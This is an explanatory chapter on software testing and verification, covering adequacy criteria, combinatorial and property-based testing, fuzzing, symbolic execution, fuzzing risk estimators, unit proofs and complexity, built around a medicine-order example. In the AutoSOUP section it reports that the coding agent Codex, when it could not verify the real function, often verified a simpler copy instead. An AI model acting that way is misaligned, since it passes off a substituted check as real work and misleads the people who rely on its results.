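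Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved a general theorem about when tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explain the two properties it requires of a test criterion:

- Reliability: if a program passes one test suite that meets the criterion, it passes every suite that meets it.
- Validity: for every error in the program, some suite that meets the criterion reveals it.

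If a criterion is both reliable and valid, one passing suite that meets it proves the program correct. Reliability means that all suites meeting the criterion pass if one does, and validity means that at least one of them would fail if the program had an error.

Branch coverage is valid for the medicine-order check because a suite with full branch coverage may include the dangerous order 1111 (all four facts "yes"). It isn't reliable, because other suites with full branch coverage leave that order out and pass. A rule to test only non-urgent orders is reliable but not valid, because every suite that follows it misses the fault and passes. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, no suite that meets it can reveal an error, so all of them pass and the criterion is reliable.

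Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no procedure can generate an adequate finite test set for every program. An adequate set always exists, since one violating input is enough for a faulty program and any test will do for a correct one. But suppose a program takes a number n, runs a second program for n steps and gives a wrong answer only if the second program has stopped by then. Running an adequate test set on the first program would reveal whether the second ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine that for all programs.

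A tester therefore has to make assumptions about the program, which Gaudel and Le Gall (2008) state as explicit hypotheses in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*. A uniformity hypothesis states that if the program passes one test in a class, it passes them all. A regularity hypothesis states that if the program passes every test up to a certain size, it also passes the larger ones. Both supplement a minimal hypothesis, which includes the condition that results do not depend on hidden state.

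Gaudel and Le Gall use the example of software that stores a collection of numbers, looks numbers up and removes them. Six rules specify its behavior, and one test per rule is enough under the simplest uniformity hypothesis. They consider that hypothesis too strong in many cases and divide the classes further, for instance by whether the number looked up was the last one added. In their experience, one or two rounds of division give what test engineers regard as good coverage. A regularity hypothesis requires some knowledge of the code, because software with room for only 100 numbers may pass every test with up to ten numbers and fail on the 101st.

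Bernot (1992) points out in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* that the number of tests depends on how much the tester is willing to assume. For software that moves between a fixed number of states, testers usually assume a limit on that number. Chow used this limit in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* to get around the general impossibility of proving software correct with a finite set of tests. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies similar methods to the software modules of autonomous systems. Its test suites prove a module correct if the module has no more than a stated number of states and can only have certain kinds of mistakes in its conditions and outputs. A run counter that goes up to 65,535 would exceed any modest limit on states.

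### Combinations of a few facts

Kuhn (2012) describes a device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute, though neither condition alone was enough. A tester can find every failure of this kind by covering all pairs of input values. More generally, a t-way test suite includes every combination of values for every set of t inputs. If every failure depends on at most t inputs, the suite triggers them all.

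Combinatorial test suites are small because each test covers many combinations at once. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives 13 tests that cover all three-way combinations of ten yes/no inputs, while testing every possible input would take 1,024. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that about 20,000 tests cover all four-way combinations of 20 inputs with ten values each, compared with 10²⁰ tests for every possible input.

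Kuhn and colleagues also examined how many conditions it takes to trigger real failures. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls, pairwise testing could have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault took four conditions to trigger. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures took one or two conditions, and none took more than six.

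Later summaries report the same limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology states in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors. It also reports that in several studies, tests covering four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Kuhn writes in *Our Research Program* that the limit is based on thousands of failure reports.

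This is good evidence about typical failures, but weaker evidence about the rarest ones. A failure that needs ten unusual conditions may never happen, so nobody would report it. The medical study also left out 233 of 342 recalls because the records didn't show how many conditions were involved. On the other hand, Kuhn and colleagues expected products already in use to have more complicated failures than software in development, but found the opposite. They acknowledge that nobody can know in advance the maximum number of conditions a failure in a new system will require, and that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

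In the medicine-order check, covering all pairs or even all triples of the four relevant facts may not be enough:

| Combinations covered | Tests (A, B, C, D) | Includes 1111 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | no |
| All triples | 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | no |
| All triples | 0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111 | yes |
| All four facts together | all 16 combinations | yes |

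The faulty program passes every test in the first two rows. The only orders there with both risks are 1101 and 1110, and it stops both. The eight tests in the second row are the orders with an odd number of ones. They cover all triples because, whatever values three of the facts have, the fourth can make the total odd. The orders with an even number of ones cover all triples for the same reason, and they include 1111. So whether a tester with eight tests finds the violation depends on which set the tester or the tester's software happens to choose.

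A tester who doesn't know which four of the 20 facts matter has to cover every group of four. There are 4,845 groups with 16 combinations each, but by Kuhn and colleagues' rule of thumb, 32 to 48 tests would cover them all. At least one of those tests would be an urgent specialist order for a patient with both risks. Unlike MC/DC, this criterion does not depend on how the programmer divided the facts among decisions. But if rule 1 applied only at weekends, and one of the other 16 facts recorded whether it was the weekend, the violation would depend on five facts and a four-way suite could miss it.

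### Evidence for the linking assumption

Once all the tests in T have passed, the linking assumption is true exactly when the program is safe on every input. Anyone who accepts it without further evidence is therefore assuming what the tests were supposed to prove.

For the medicine-order check, the code provides that evidence. The program reads only A, B, C and D, and the safety property involves only A and B, so the other 16 facts cannot affect whether an order violates it. Sixteen tests are therefore enough to determine whether the program is safe for all 1,048,576 orders. The current program is unsafe because 1111 fails. If the hospital changed rule 1 so that it never applied to patients with both risks, the same 16 tests would pass and, together with this reading of the code, prove the new program safe.

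Geller uses eleven tests and a short mathematical argument to prove a claim about infinitely many inputs. The example is a function that subtracts 10 from any whole number above 100. For any other number, it adds 11 and then applies itself twice in a row. The claim is that it returns 91 for every whole number up to 101. Geller runs it on the numbers from 91 to 101, gets 91 each time, and then proves that every smaller number eventually leads to one of those eleven. The tests replace the most tedious part of the usual proof.

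*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests can also establish whether a program is equivalent to a correct version if both belong to a known finite set of programs. The expected number of tests grows at most logarithmically with the size of that set. Mutation testing would therefore give a proof if the program were certain to be either correct or one of the mutants. The medicine-order check is neither correct nor one of the mutants, because its fault is a missing condition.

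Testers can also try to refute a linking assumption by running tests that would be redundant if it were true. If the age limit divides patients into only two classes, after tests at 40 and 70, further tests at 0, 64, 65 and 105 should reveal nothing new. A wrong result at 65 would show that both the program and the assumption are wrong. The engineers who believed that no division could reach certain entries in the Pentium's table could also have tested that belief by looking for a division that reached one of them.

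## Searching for violating inputs

A computer that picks medicine orders at random finds a violating one after 16 attempts on average, without anyone having to think of urgent specialist orders first. Most faults are harder to find, so testers have built tools that search for failures, either by tracking which code each input runs or by working out from the code which input would cause a failure.

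A search needs a test oracle that works on inputs nobody has seen before, so it can use a safety property but not a list of expected results.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool makes up the inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. For the medicine-order check, the test could look like this:

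```
for any order:
    if order.blood_thinner and order.weak_kidneys:
        assert check(order) == "stop"
```

The tool then does the following:

1. It generates an order by choosing each of the 20 facts at random.
2. It runs the program on the order and checks the property. It repeats this until an order fails or a set number, often 100, have passed.
3. If an order fails, it shrinks the order by changing one "yes" at a time to "no" and keeping each change that still leaves a failure.

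The chance that 100 such orders all miss the violation is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.2%. The first failing order will have about twelve facts set to "yes": the four that matter and about eight that don't. Shrinking removes the eight, so the programmer sees an order in which only A, B, C and D hold.

Whether the tool finds a violation depends heavily on how it generates inputs. If the programmer makes the orders more realistic by giving each fact a 5% chance of being true, the violation rate falls to 1 in 160,000, and a test of 100 orders will almost certainly miss the violation. Estimating how often a program fails requires realistic inputs, but they are often a poor way to find a failure.

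### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Random generation is slow to find a failure that depends on one exact value. Molnar's Microsoft Research slides, *Whitebox Fuzzing*, give the example of a program that takes a 32-bit number x, adds 3 and fails if the result is 13. Only one of the 2³² possible numbers makes it fail, so random guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, which takes about 72 minutes at a million tries a second. If a second 32-bit number also had to equal one exact value, it would take about 585,000 years.

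Fuzzing means running a program automatically on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. The oracle is usually a crash. Testers often add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it uses memory it shouldn't. A blackbox fuzzer pays no attention to what happens inside the program. A coverage-guided fuzzer, also called a greybox fuzzer, records which code each input runs and builds on the inputs that reach something new. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, part of the manual for a widely used fuzzer, outlines the procedure:

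1. Load some starting inputs, called seeds, into a queue.
2. Take the next input from the queue.
3. Trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
4. Make many small random changes to it and run the program on each result.
5. Add any result that reaches new code to the queue, and return to step 2.

Suppose the program compares x with the dangerous number one byte at a time and stops at the first byte that differs. When the fuzzer finds the right first byte, the program runs the second comparison. That code hasn't run before, so the fuzzer saves the input and changes the other bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so finding all four takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about 4,000 if the fuzzer also has to guess which byte to change.

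However, programs normally compare all 32 bits at once, so an input with three correct bytes takes the same branch as an input with none. The fuzzer then has to guess all four bytes at once. Some fuzzers avoid this by splitting such comparisons into four one-byte comparisons before fuzzing begins.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and collects the conditions it must satisfy to follow a particular path through the program. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* describes a version that begins with an ordinary run. On Molnar's example it works like this:

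1. Run the program on any number, say x = 5.
2. Record the condition that decided the path, which is x + 3 ≠ 13.
3. Negate it to get x + 3 = 13.
4. Pass the new condition to a solver, which returns x = 10.
5. Run the program on 10, where it fails.

| Method | Feedback it uses | Runs to find the number |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 4.3 billion on average |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing, one comparison | whether the whole number matches | 4.3 billion on average |
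| Coverage-guided fuzzing, four comparisons | whether each byte matches | about 1,000 |
| Symbolic execution | the condition itself | 2 |

The same method finds the fault in the medicine-order check if the tool adds the safety property to the conditions. A solver given the conditions for both rule 1 (C and D) and a violation (A and B) returns 1111. Coverage feedback would not lead a fuzzer to this order, because it produces the same coverage record as the harmless order 0011.

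The main difficulty with symbolic execution is the number of paths, which also makes full path coverage impractical. Another program in Molnar's slides has 16 paths, though it only compares four characters with "bad!" and counts the matches. Some conditions, such as those in cryptography, are also designed to be hard to solve.

Tools can find many faults even when they explore only some of the paths. *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, by Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, describes how Microsoft used the method on hundreds of Windows applications from 2007 to 2012, which took more than 400 machine-years of computing. The method found a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing revealed during the development of Windows 7.

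### The FFmpeg counter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, which most browsers and streaming services use to process video. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Anthropic said automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the problem (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

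*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the fault in how FFmpeg handles H.264 video. Each H.264 frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the value 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". But the slice counter has no upper limit, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes an empty position for part of that slice, writes to the wrong place in memory and crashes.

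Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, so ordinary use never triggers the fault. The marker value dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code made it dangerous. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the fault as critical, because they thought an attacker would struggle to do more than cause a crash.

Coverage feedback doesn't help a fuzzer reach 65,536 slices. AFL++ counts how often an input makes the program move from one block of code to another, but AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains that it sorts these counts into eight ranges, the last of which is "128+", and ignores changes within a range. It therefore treats a file that runs the slice-numbering code 60,000 times the same as one that runs it 128 times. If the fuzzer did produce a file with thousands of slices, the trimming step would tend to remove most of them.

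Coverage doesn't reveal the collision either. In ordinary videos, neighbouring parts of a picture often belong to the same slice, so a false match in FFmpeg takes a branch that those videos have already covered, and the first visible sign is the crash. Symbolic execution is also difficult here because it would have to follow the program through 65,536 slices and collect conditions from each.

A unit test could check the comparison directly, without a huge frame, by setting the slice number to 65,535. To write it, the programmer would only have to notice that the table stores 16-bit numbers while the counter can go higher. The mismatch is easy to see when comparing the two pieces of code, but running more inputs doesn't draw attention to it.

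### AI models that read code

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the source code of a program, a running copy on an isolated system and a short instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code for possible faults, then ran the program to check each one, adding debugging code where necessary. Finally, it reported either that it had found nothing or a bug with an input to demonstrate it.

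To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file. The model had rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the copies started with the highest-rated ones. A final copy checked each report and filtered out trivial problems.

The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several other vulnerabilities. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of the whole search is therefore a fairer measure of the cost of finding the bug.

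Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because reviewers prioritize the most serious ones. Confirmed findings also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, and some of those may be wrong.

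Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a blog post from June, complained that Anthropic refused to release details and that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities reported to them. The slow pace is weak evidence against the findings, since maintainers need time to write fixes, but most of the findings lack the confirmation that a fix would provide.

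The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, were less impressed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg describes a report they received in May 2026 on a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

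The oracle may partly explain the difference from FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, which AddressSanitizer can confirm. All 112 such bugs that an earlier model reported to the makers of Firefox were genuine. The curl scan found no memory errors and checked its candidates by rereading the source code. Whether the remaining behaviour was a vulnerability depended on curl's guarantees to its users. A model searching the medicine-order check would face the same problem, because without the hospital's safety property it couldn't determine whether rule 1 was a fault or a deliberate exception.

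Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, far more than the Mythos report, although they were used when more easy bugs remained. He still considers AI tools much better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers. The Mythos report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

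### Test generators and formal verifiers

A formal verifier tries to prove that a program has no error, but it can also find errors, because a failed proof may reveal an input that causes one. In *Testing in Formal Verification via Witness Generation (Empirical Evaluation)*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz (2026) used the results of two 2025 competitions to compare verifiers with test generators. Every C program contained a known error, and each tool had up to 15 minutes of computing time per program.

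| Programs | Errors found by the best test generator | Errors found by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1,074 suited to test generation | 832 | 706 |
| All 2,929 | 848 | 1,943 |

The test generators' competition uses only programs suited to test generation, which must, among other things, take input and always finish. The second row is therefore weak evidence of how well the generators search. Many of the best generators also use solvers, so this is not a clean comparison between running programs and reasoning about them.

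The tools often found different errors. Beyer and colleagues ran tools in pairs, giving each pair the same total computing time as one verifier alone. CPAchecker, the best verifier at finding errors, and a purely random tester together solved 125 tasks that CPAchecker alone did not, but lost 33 because CPAchecker had less time. Pairing UAutomizer, a verifier that is better at proofs, with Kleef, a test generator that uses symbolic execution, gained 893 tasks and lost 132. A team that can run both kinds of tool therefore has good reason to do so.

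### When a search finds nothing

A fuzzer that has run for a week without a crash may have nothing left to find, or may be about to find something new. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed telling these situations apart with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If a forest survey keeps turning up species seen only once, many more probably remain undiscovered.

In fuzzing, the species are behaviours, such as paths through the program. Let n be the number of runs and f₁ the number of behaviours seen in exactly one run. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is

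$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why this works, suppose each run shows one behaviour, and behaviour i has probability pᵢ. On average,

$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Suppose each run independently shows one behaviour, and behaviour i has probability pᵢ. The chance that the next run shows a behaviour missing from the first n is, on average, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of behaviours seen exactly once in those n runs, divided by n, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare behaviours. The number of behaviours seen once, divided by n, therefore estimates the chance that the next run shows a new one.

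Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 paths that only one input had followed, which gives an estimated chance of 7 in a million that the next input would follow a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the estimate was 0.8 in a million. At that rate, AFL needed about 15 minutes to find another path, so Böhme suggested that a tester should probably stop.

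Böhme also uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, since a first crash would be a new behaviour. This bound is loose. If the 63.6 million inputs had been independent draws, the rule of three would give a bound on the crash rate about 150 times lower. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether further fuzzing is likely to reach anything new.

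### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds, in the proportions in which it generates them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), also by Böhme, says that for security, the estimate applies to an attacker who has similar or fewer resources and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. In the case of the FFmpeg fault, a fuzzer that almost never produces a frame with 65,536 slices could correctly report a tiny chance of finding anything new, while somebody who reads the code can construct such a frame directly.

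The mathematics also assumes that runs are independent and that the chance of each behaviour stays the same. Coverage-guided fuzzers break these assumptions by design, because each input they save makes nearby behaviours more likely. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimates designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided fuzzing, although Böhme's first experiments had suggested that the estimate worked well there. A tester who relied on these estimates might stop a search that needed to run many times longer to reach the desired level of risk.

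Even with independent runs, the estimate can be far too high if one run shows many behaviours at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* in which the hundredth run enters a long stretch of new code. The number of code blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. The example has three such runs, so the estimate is 3%.

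Lee and Böhme tested both methods by fuzzing eight programs for 24 hours without coverage guidance, then continuing for another 24 hours to see how often they reached new code. The median error of their method was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. Their method detected this after seven minutes, but Good-Turing took almost six hours.

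Their estimates were much less accurate for bugs, because most new code is harmless. In four programs with known crashes, even the improved method's estimates of the chance of finding a bug were roughly 40 to 350 times too high. In coverage-guided fuzzing, one existing correction typically gave estimates about 2,600 times too low. Another gave estimates about 70 times too high, which Lee and Böhme's improvement reduced to about 33 times. Overestimating the chance wastes computing time, but a team that underestimates it may release unsafe software.

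Researchers are still looking for better estimators and better ways to test them. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), estimators found by an automatic search had lower average squared errors than Good-Turing on several artificial distributions, in some cases by half. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025), Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues address the related problem of estimating how much code a fuzzer can ever reach. This amount is unknown for most real programs, so they plan to generate large artificial programs where it is known.

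None of these estimates applies to ordinary users, because a fuzzer's inputs don't occur in the same proportions as real ones. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to reports from people who try software before its release. Here n is the number of times a user met a defect, and f₁ is the number of defects that only one user met. The result is an upper bound only on average, although they call it conservative. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it fell below the true value 47% of the time.

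The method also depends on users noticing the defect. When the hospital's program wrongly approves an order, the doctor gets the medicine and has no reason to report anything. So a trial could end with no reports and an estimate of zero, even if the program approved several dangerous orders.

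## Proving that no violating input exists

A hospital can show that its medicine-order check is safe without running it. The code determines which orders the program approves, so an engineer can translate the code into a logical formula and have a solver search for values that violate the safety property. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the program is safe on every order the formula describes.

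### The medicine-order check as a formula

Write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". The program approves an order if it is urgent and comes from a specialist (C and D), or if the patient does not have both risks (A and B):

$$\text{approve}=(C\land D)\lor\neg(A\land B)$$

A violation is an approval for a patient with both risks, so the solver looks for values that make this formula true:

$$\big((C\land D)\lor\neg(A\land B)\big)\land A\land B$$

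Many solvers work on a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Here the list is:

- A
- B
- C, or not A, or not B
- D, or not A, or not B

A and B must both be "yes". The two longer clauses can then hold only if C and D are also "yes", so the solver returns 1111, the order the developer's tests left out. On a harder formula, the solver also has to guess some values, work out what follows, and undo any guess that leads to a contradiction.

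Now swap the first two rules, so that the program stops every order with both risks before it considers urgency. It then approves an order only if A or B is "no", and the list becomes:

- A
- B
- not A, or not B

If A and B are both "yes", the last clause is false, so no values satisfy the list. This proves the safety property for all 1,048,576 orders. The formula doesn't include the other 16 facts, so the proof would still hold if each order also had a dose, a date and a free-text note, although nobody could then test every order.

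### Loops and bounded model checking

A loop is harder to turn into a formula because the number of times it runs can depend on the input. Bounded model checking replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. A tool can then translate the loop-free program into a formula for a solver.

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre et al., 2026) gives an example of a function that writes n records into an array with ten places. The programmer typed "i ≤ n" instead of "i < n" as the loop condition, so the loop writes one record too many. When n is ten, the eleventh write lands outside the array. A checker that copies the loop ten times misses this fault and needs an eleventh copy to find it.

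The engineer also has to specify which values n can take. If the engineer assumes that n is below 10, the checker finds no violation, because nine records plus the extra one still fit. A result of "no violation" therefore covers only the inputs and loop lengths that the engineer allowed. If the checker can also show that no permitted input makes the loop run past the length limit, the result covers every permitted input.

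### Unit proofs

Engineers often apply bounded model checking to one function at a time by writing a unit proof. For the medicine-order check it could look like this:

```
order = any_order()
assume(order.blood_thinner and order.weak_kidneys)
assert check(order) == "stop"
```

This resembles a unit test, but "any_order()" stands for every possible order at once. The second line limits the proof to patients with both risks. If a function calls other functions, its unit proof also specifies what those functions may return.

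Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, measured how well the method finds memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. One researcher reintroduced 89 known errors into four operating systems for small devices by undoing the fixes. Other researchers wrote 73 unit proofs, knowing which functions were faulty but not what the faults were.

| Outcome | Errors |
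|---|---|
| Found by the original unit proofs | 66 |
| Found after allowing longer loops or strings, or including more code | 8 |
| Not found | 15 |

The unit proofs also revealed 19 previously unreported errors. The researchers knew that every function contained a fault, which may have made them more persistent than an ordinary team.

Some of the eight errors in the middle row show that coverage can be misleading even in a proof. The researchers let a loop run longer only if some code had not yet been reached. A short string was enough to reach the code that copied strings, so they didn't try the longer strings that would have overflowed the available space. Ten of the 15 errors that the proofs never found were missed because the checker ran out of memory.

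The researchers timed how long it took to write their last 21 unit proofs, after they had practised on 52 others. Half of those 21 took 72 minutes or less, not counting the work of setting up each operating system. Half of all the proofs, including the earlier ones, ran in 25 seconds or less.

A wrong assumption can make a unit proof almost worthless. The developers of FreeRTOS, one of the four systems, had written their own unit proofs. In one, a mistaken assumption fixed a network packet's length at an invalid value, so the checker could reach only about 11% of the code. An engineer who assumed that specialists never place urgent orders could likewise "prove" the faulty medicine-order check safe. Measuring how much code the permitted inputs can reach is a good way to catch such mistakes.

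AutoSOUP uses a language model to help write unit proofs. The model suggests how much code to include, how long each loop may run and what to assume about the inputs. Ordinary software checks that each suggestion compiles, reaches the right function and doesn't reduce coverage. If a proof needs an assumption to rule out an error, the model examines the rest of the program to check whether the assumption always holds.

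AutoSOUP produced valid unit proofs for 93% of 57 functions with known vulnerabilities. Each proof took just over two hours and cost about $3. The tool exposed 40 of the 60 vulnerabilities in those functions, compared with 25 for Seeker, an earlier verification tool, and 17 for the coding agent Codex working without AutoSOUP's structure. In six of its 20 misses, AutoSOUP reached the dangerous code but found that the surrounding program ruled out the inputs needed to cause harm.

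Codex was faster and cheaper, but only 32% of its proofs were valid. When it couldn't get the real function to compile or pass through the checker, it often wrote a simpler copy and verified that instead. After reviewing some of AutoSOUP's reports, the researchers confirmed that it had found 20 new vulnerabilities. AutoSOUP's proofs depend on the model's judgment of whether the rest of the program satisfies each assumption, and they apply only to the code and loop lengths they include.

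### Proofs that cover loops of any length

Abstract interpretation avoids copying loops by keeping a rough description of the values a program can produce. In the array example, the tool might record only the smallest and largest possible values of i. If n is at most 10 and the loop continues while i < n, every write uses a value of i between 0 and 9. These are all valid indexes into the array, so the tool has proved the writes safe without following each pass through the loop.

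The rough description can also cause false alarms. Suppose the tool records the possible values of each fact in the repaired medicine-order check separately. In an approved order, either A or B can be "yes", but not both. The tool records only that each can be "yes", so it warns of a violation that cannot occur. Recording combinations of facts would remove the false alarm but take more work.

Engineers can also prove a program safe by finding an invariant, a statement about its state that remains true however long it runs. Kang and Kim list what the invariant must do:

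1. It holds when the program starts.
2. If it holds before a step, it holds after the step.
3. It rules out a violation.

FFmpeg had a fault in which a slice number could reach 65,535, the value reserved for "no slice yet". To rule this out, an engineer could try to prove the invariant "the slice number is below 65,535". The invariant holds at the start, but the proof fails at the step from 65,534 to 65,535, which is where the fault occurs. If the program refused any further slices at 65,534, every step would preserve the invariant and the proof would cover frames of any length.

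A proof step can fail even when the program is safe, because the invariant leaves out a fact that the proof needs. The engineer then has to add that fact. Finding a good invariant is usually the hardest part of the proof.

For large proofs, engineers use a proof assistant such as Lean. A person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Engineers have verified real systems with machine-checked proofs, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the IronFleet distributed systems.

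### Why finding a violation can be hard

Anyone can check a violating input by running the program on it, but finding one can take far longer. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The question of whether a formula has a solution is in NP because the solution itself is the evidence.

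This question is also NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Finding violating inputs is at least as hard, because for any formula we can write a program that does something forbidden exactly when its input makes the formula true. A tool that could quickly find a violating input in every such program could quickly solve every formula.

To certify the program as safe, the tool must show that the formula has no solution, which is a coNP-hard problem. coNP, the counterpart of NP, is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the question "is this program safe?", that evidence is a violating input. Nobody knows whether every "yes" answer has short evidence too.

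Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete and warns that a check could take longer than the age of the universe. But this result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show that a particular program is hard to verify. Developers can also write programs with verification in mind. In the study of 73 unit proofs, Amusuo and colleagues found that the length of the code explained only 3% of the variation in running time, while the size of the resulting formula explained 85%.

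### Running the program and reading its code

Suppose a program has N possible inputs and a tester can run it but not read its code. If exactly one input causes a violation, the tester needs about N/2 runs on average to find it. To certify the program as safe, the tester has to run all N inputs, because a program that fails only on an untested input would have produced the same results so far as a safe program.

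Finding a violation by reading the code may take far less work than finding it by testing. If the medicine-order check failed only when all 20 facts were "yes", a tester would need about 524,000 runs on average to find the failure. A solver would get a formula that requires each fact to be "yes" and return the failing order immediately.

A tester who can only run the program learns about it only from those runs, so a faster computer doesn't change the number of runs needed to rule out a violation. This would be true even if P equalled NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

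A tool that reads the code is limited by how much computation it needs. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic changed what computer scientists know about this limit by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to solve logical formulas grows exponentially (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

The precise version concerns 3-SAT, the problem of solving formulas with at most three parts in each clause, like the medicine formula above. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page last checked in August 2026, the best known algorithm for n yes/no variables takes about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps, far fewer than the 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations to try without reading the formula. Under the hypothesis, researchers might reduce 1.307 further, but never below some fixed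 number above 1.

OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, according to Aaronson (2026). Because the exponent grows more slowly than n, the algorithm takes fewer than cⁿ steps for any fixed c above 1 once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which also counts the solutions, with a proof in Lean. If the formula describes the violations of a rule system, dividing that count by the number of possible inputs gives the violation rate when all inputs are equally likely.

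These results remove the basis for any claim that relied on the hypothesis to show that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. They don't show that P equals NP, because exp(n/√log n) still grows faster than any fixed power of n. They also don't make solvers faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination if the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a formula large enough to benefit.

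### Programs with no limit on time or memory

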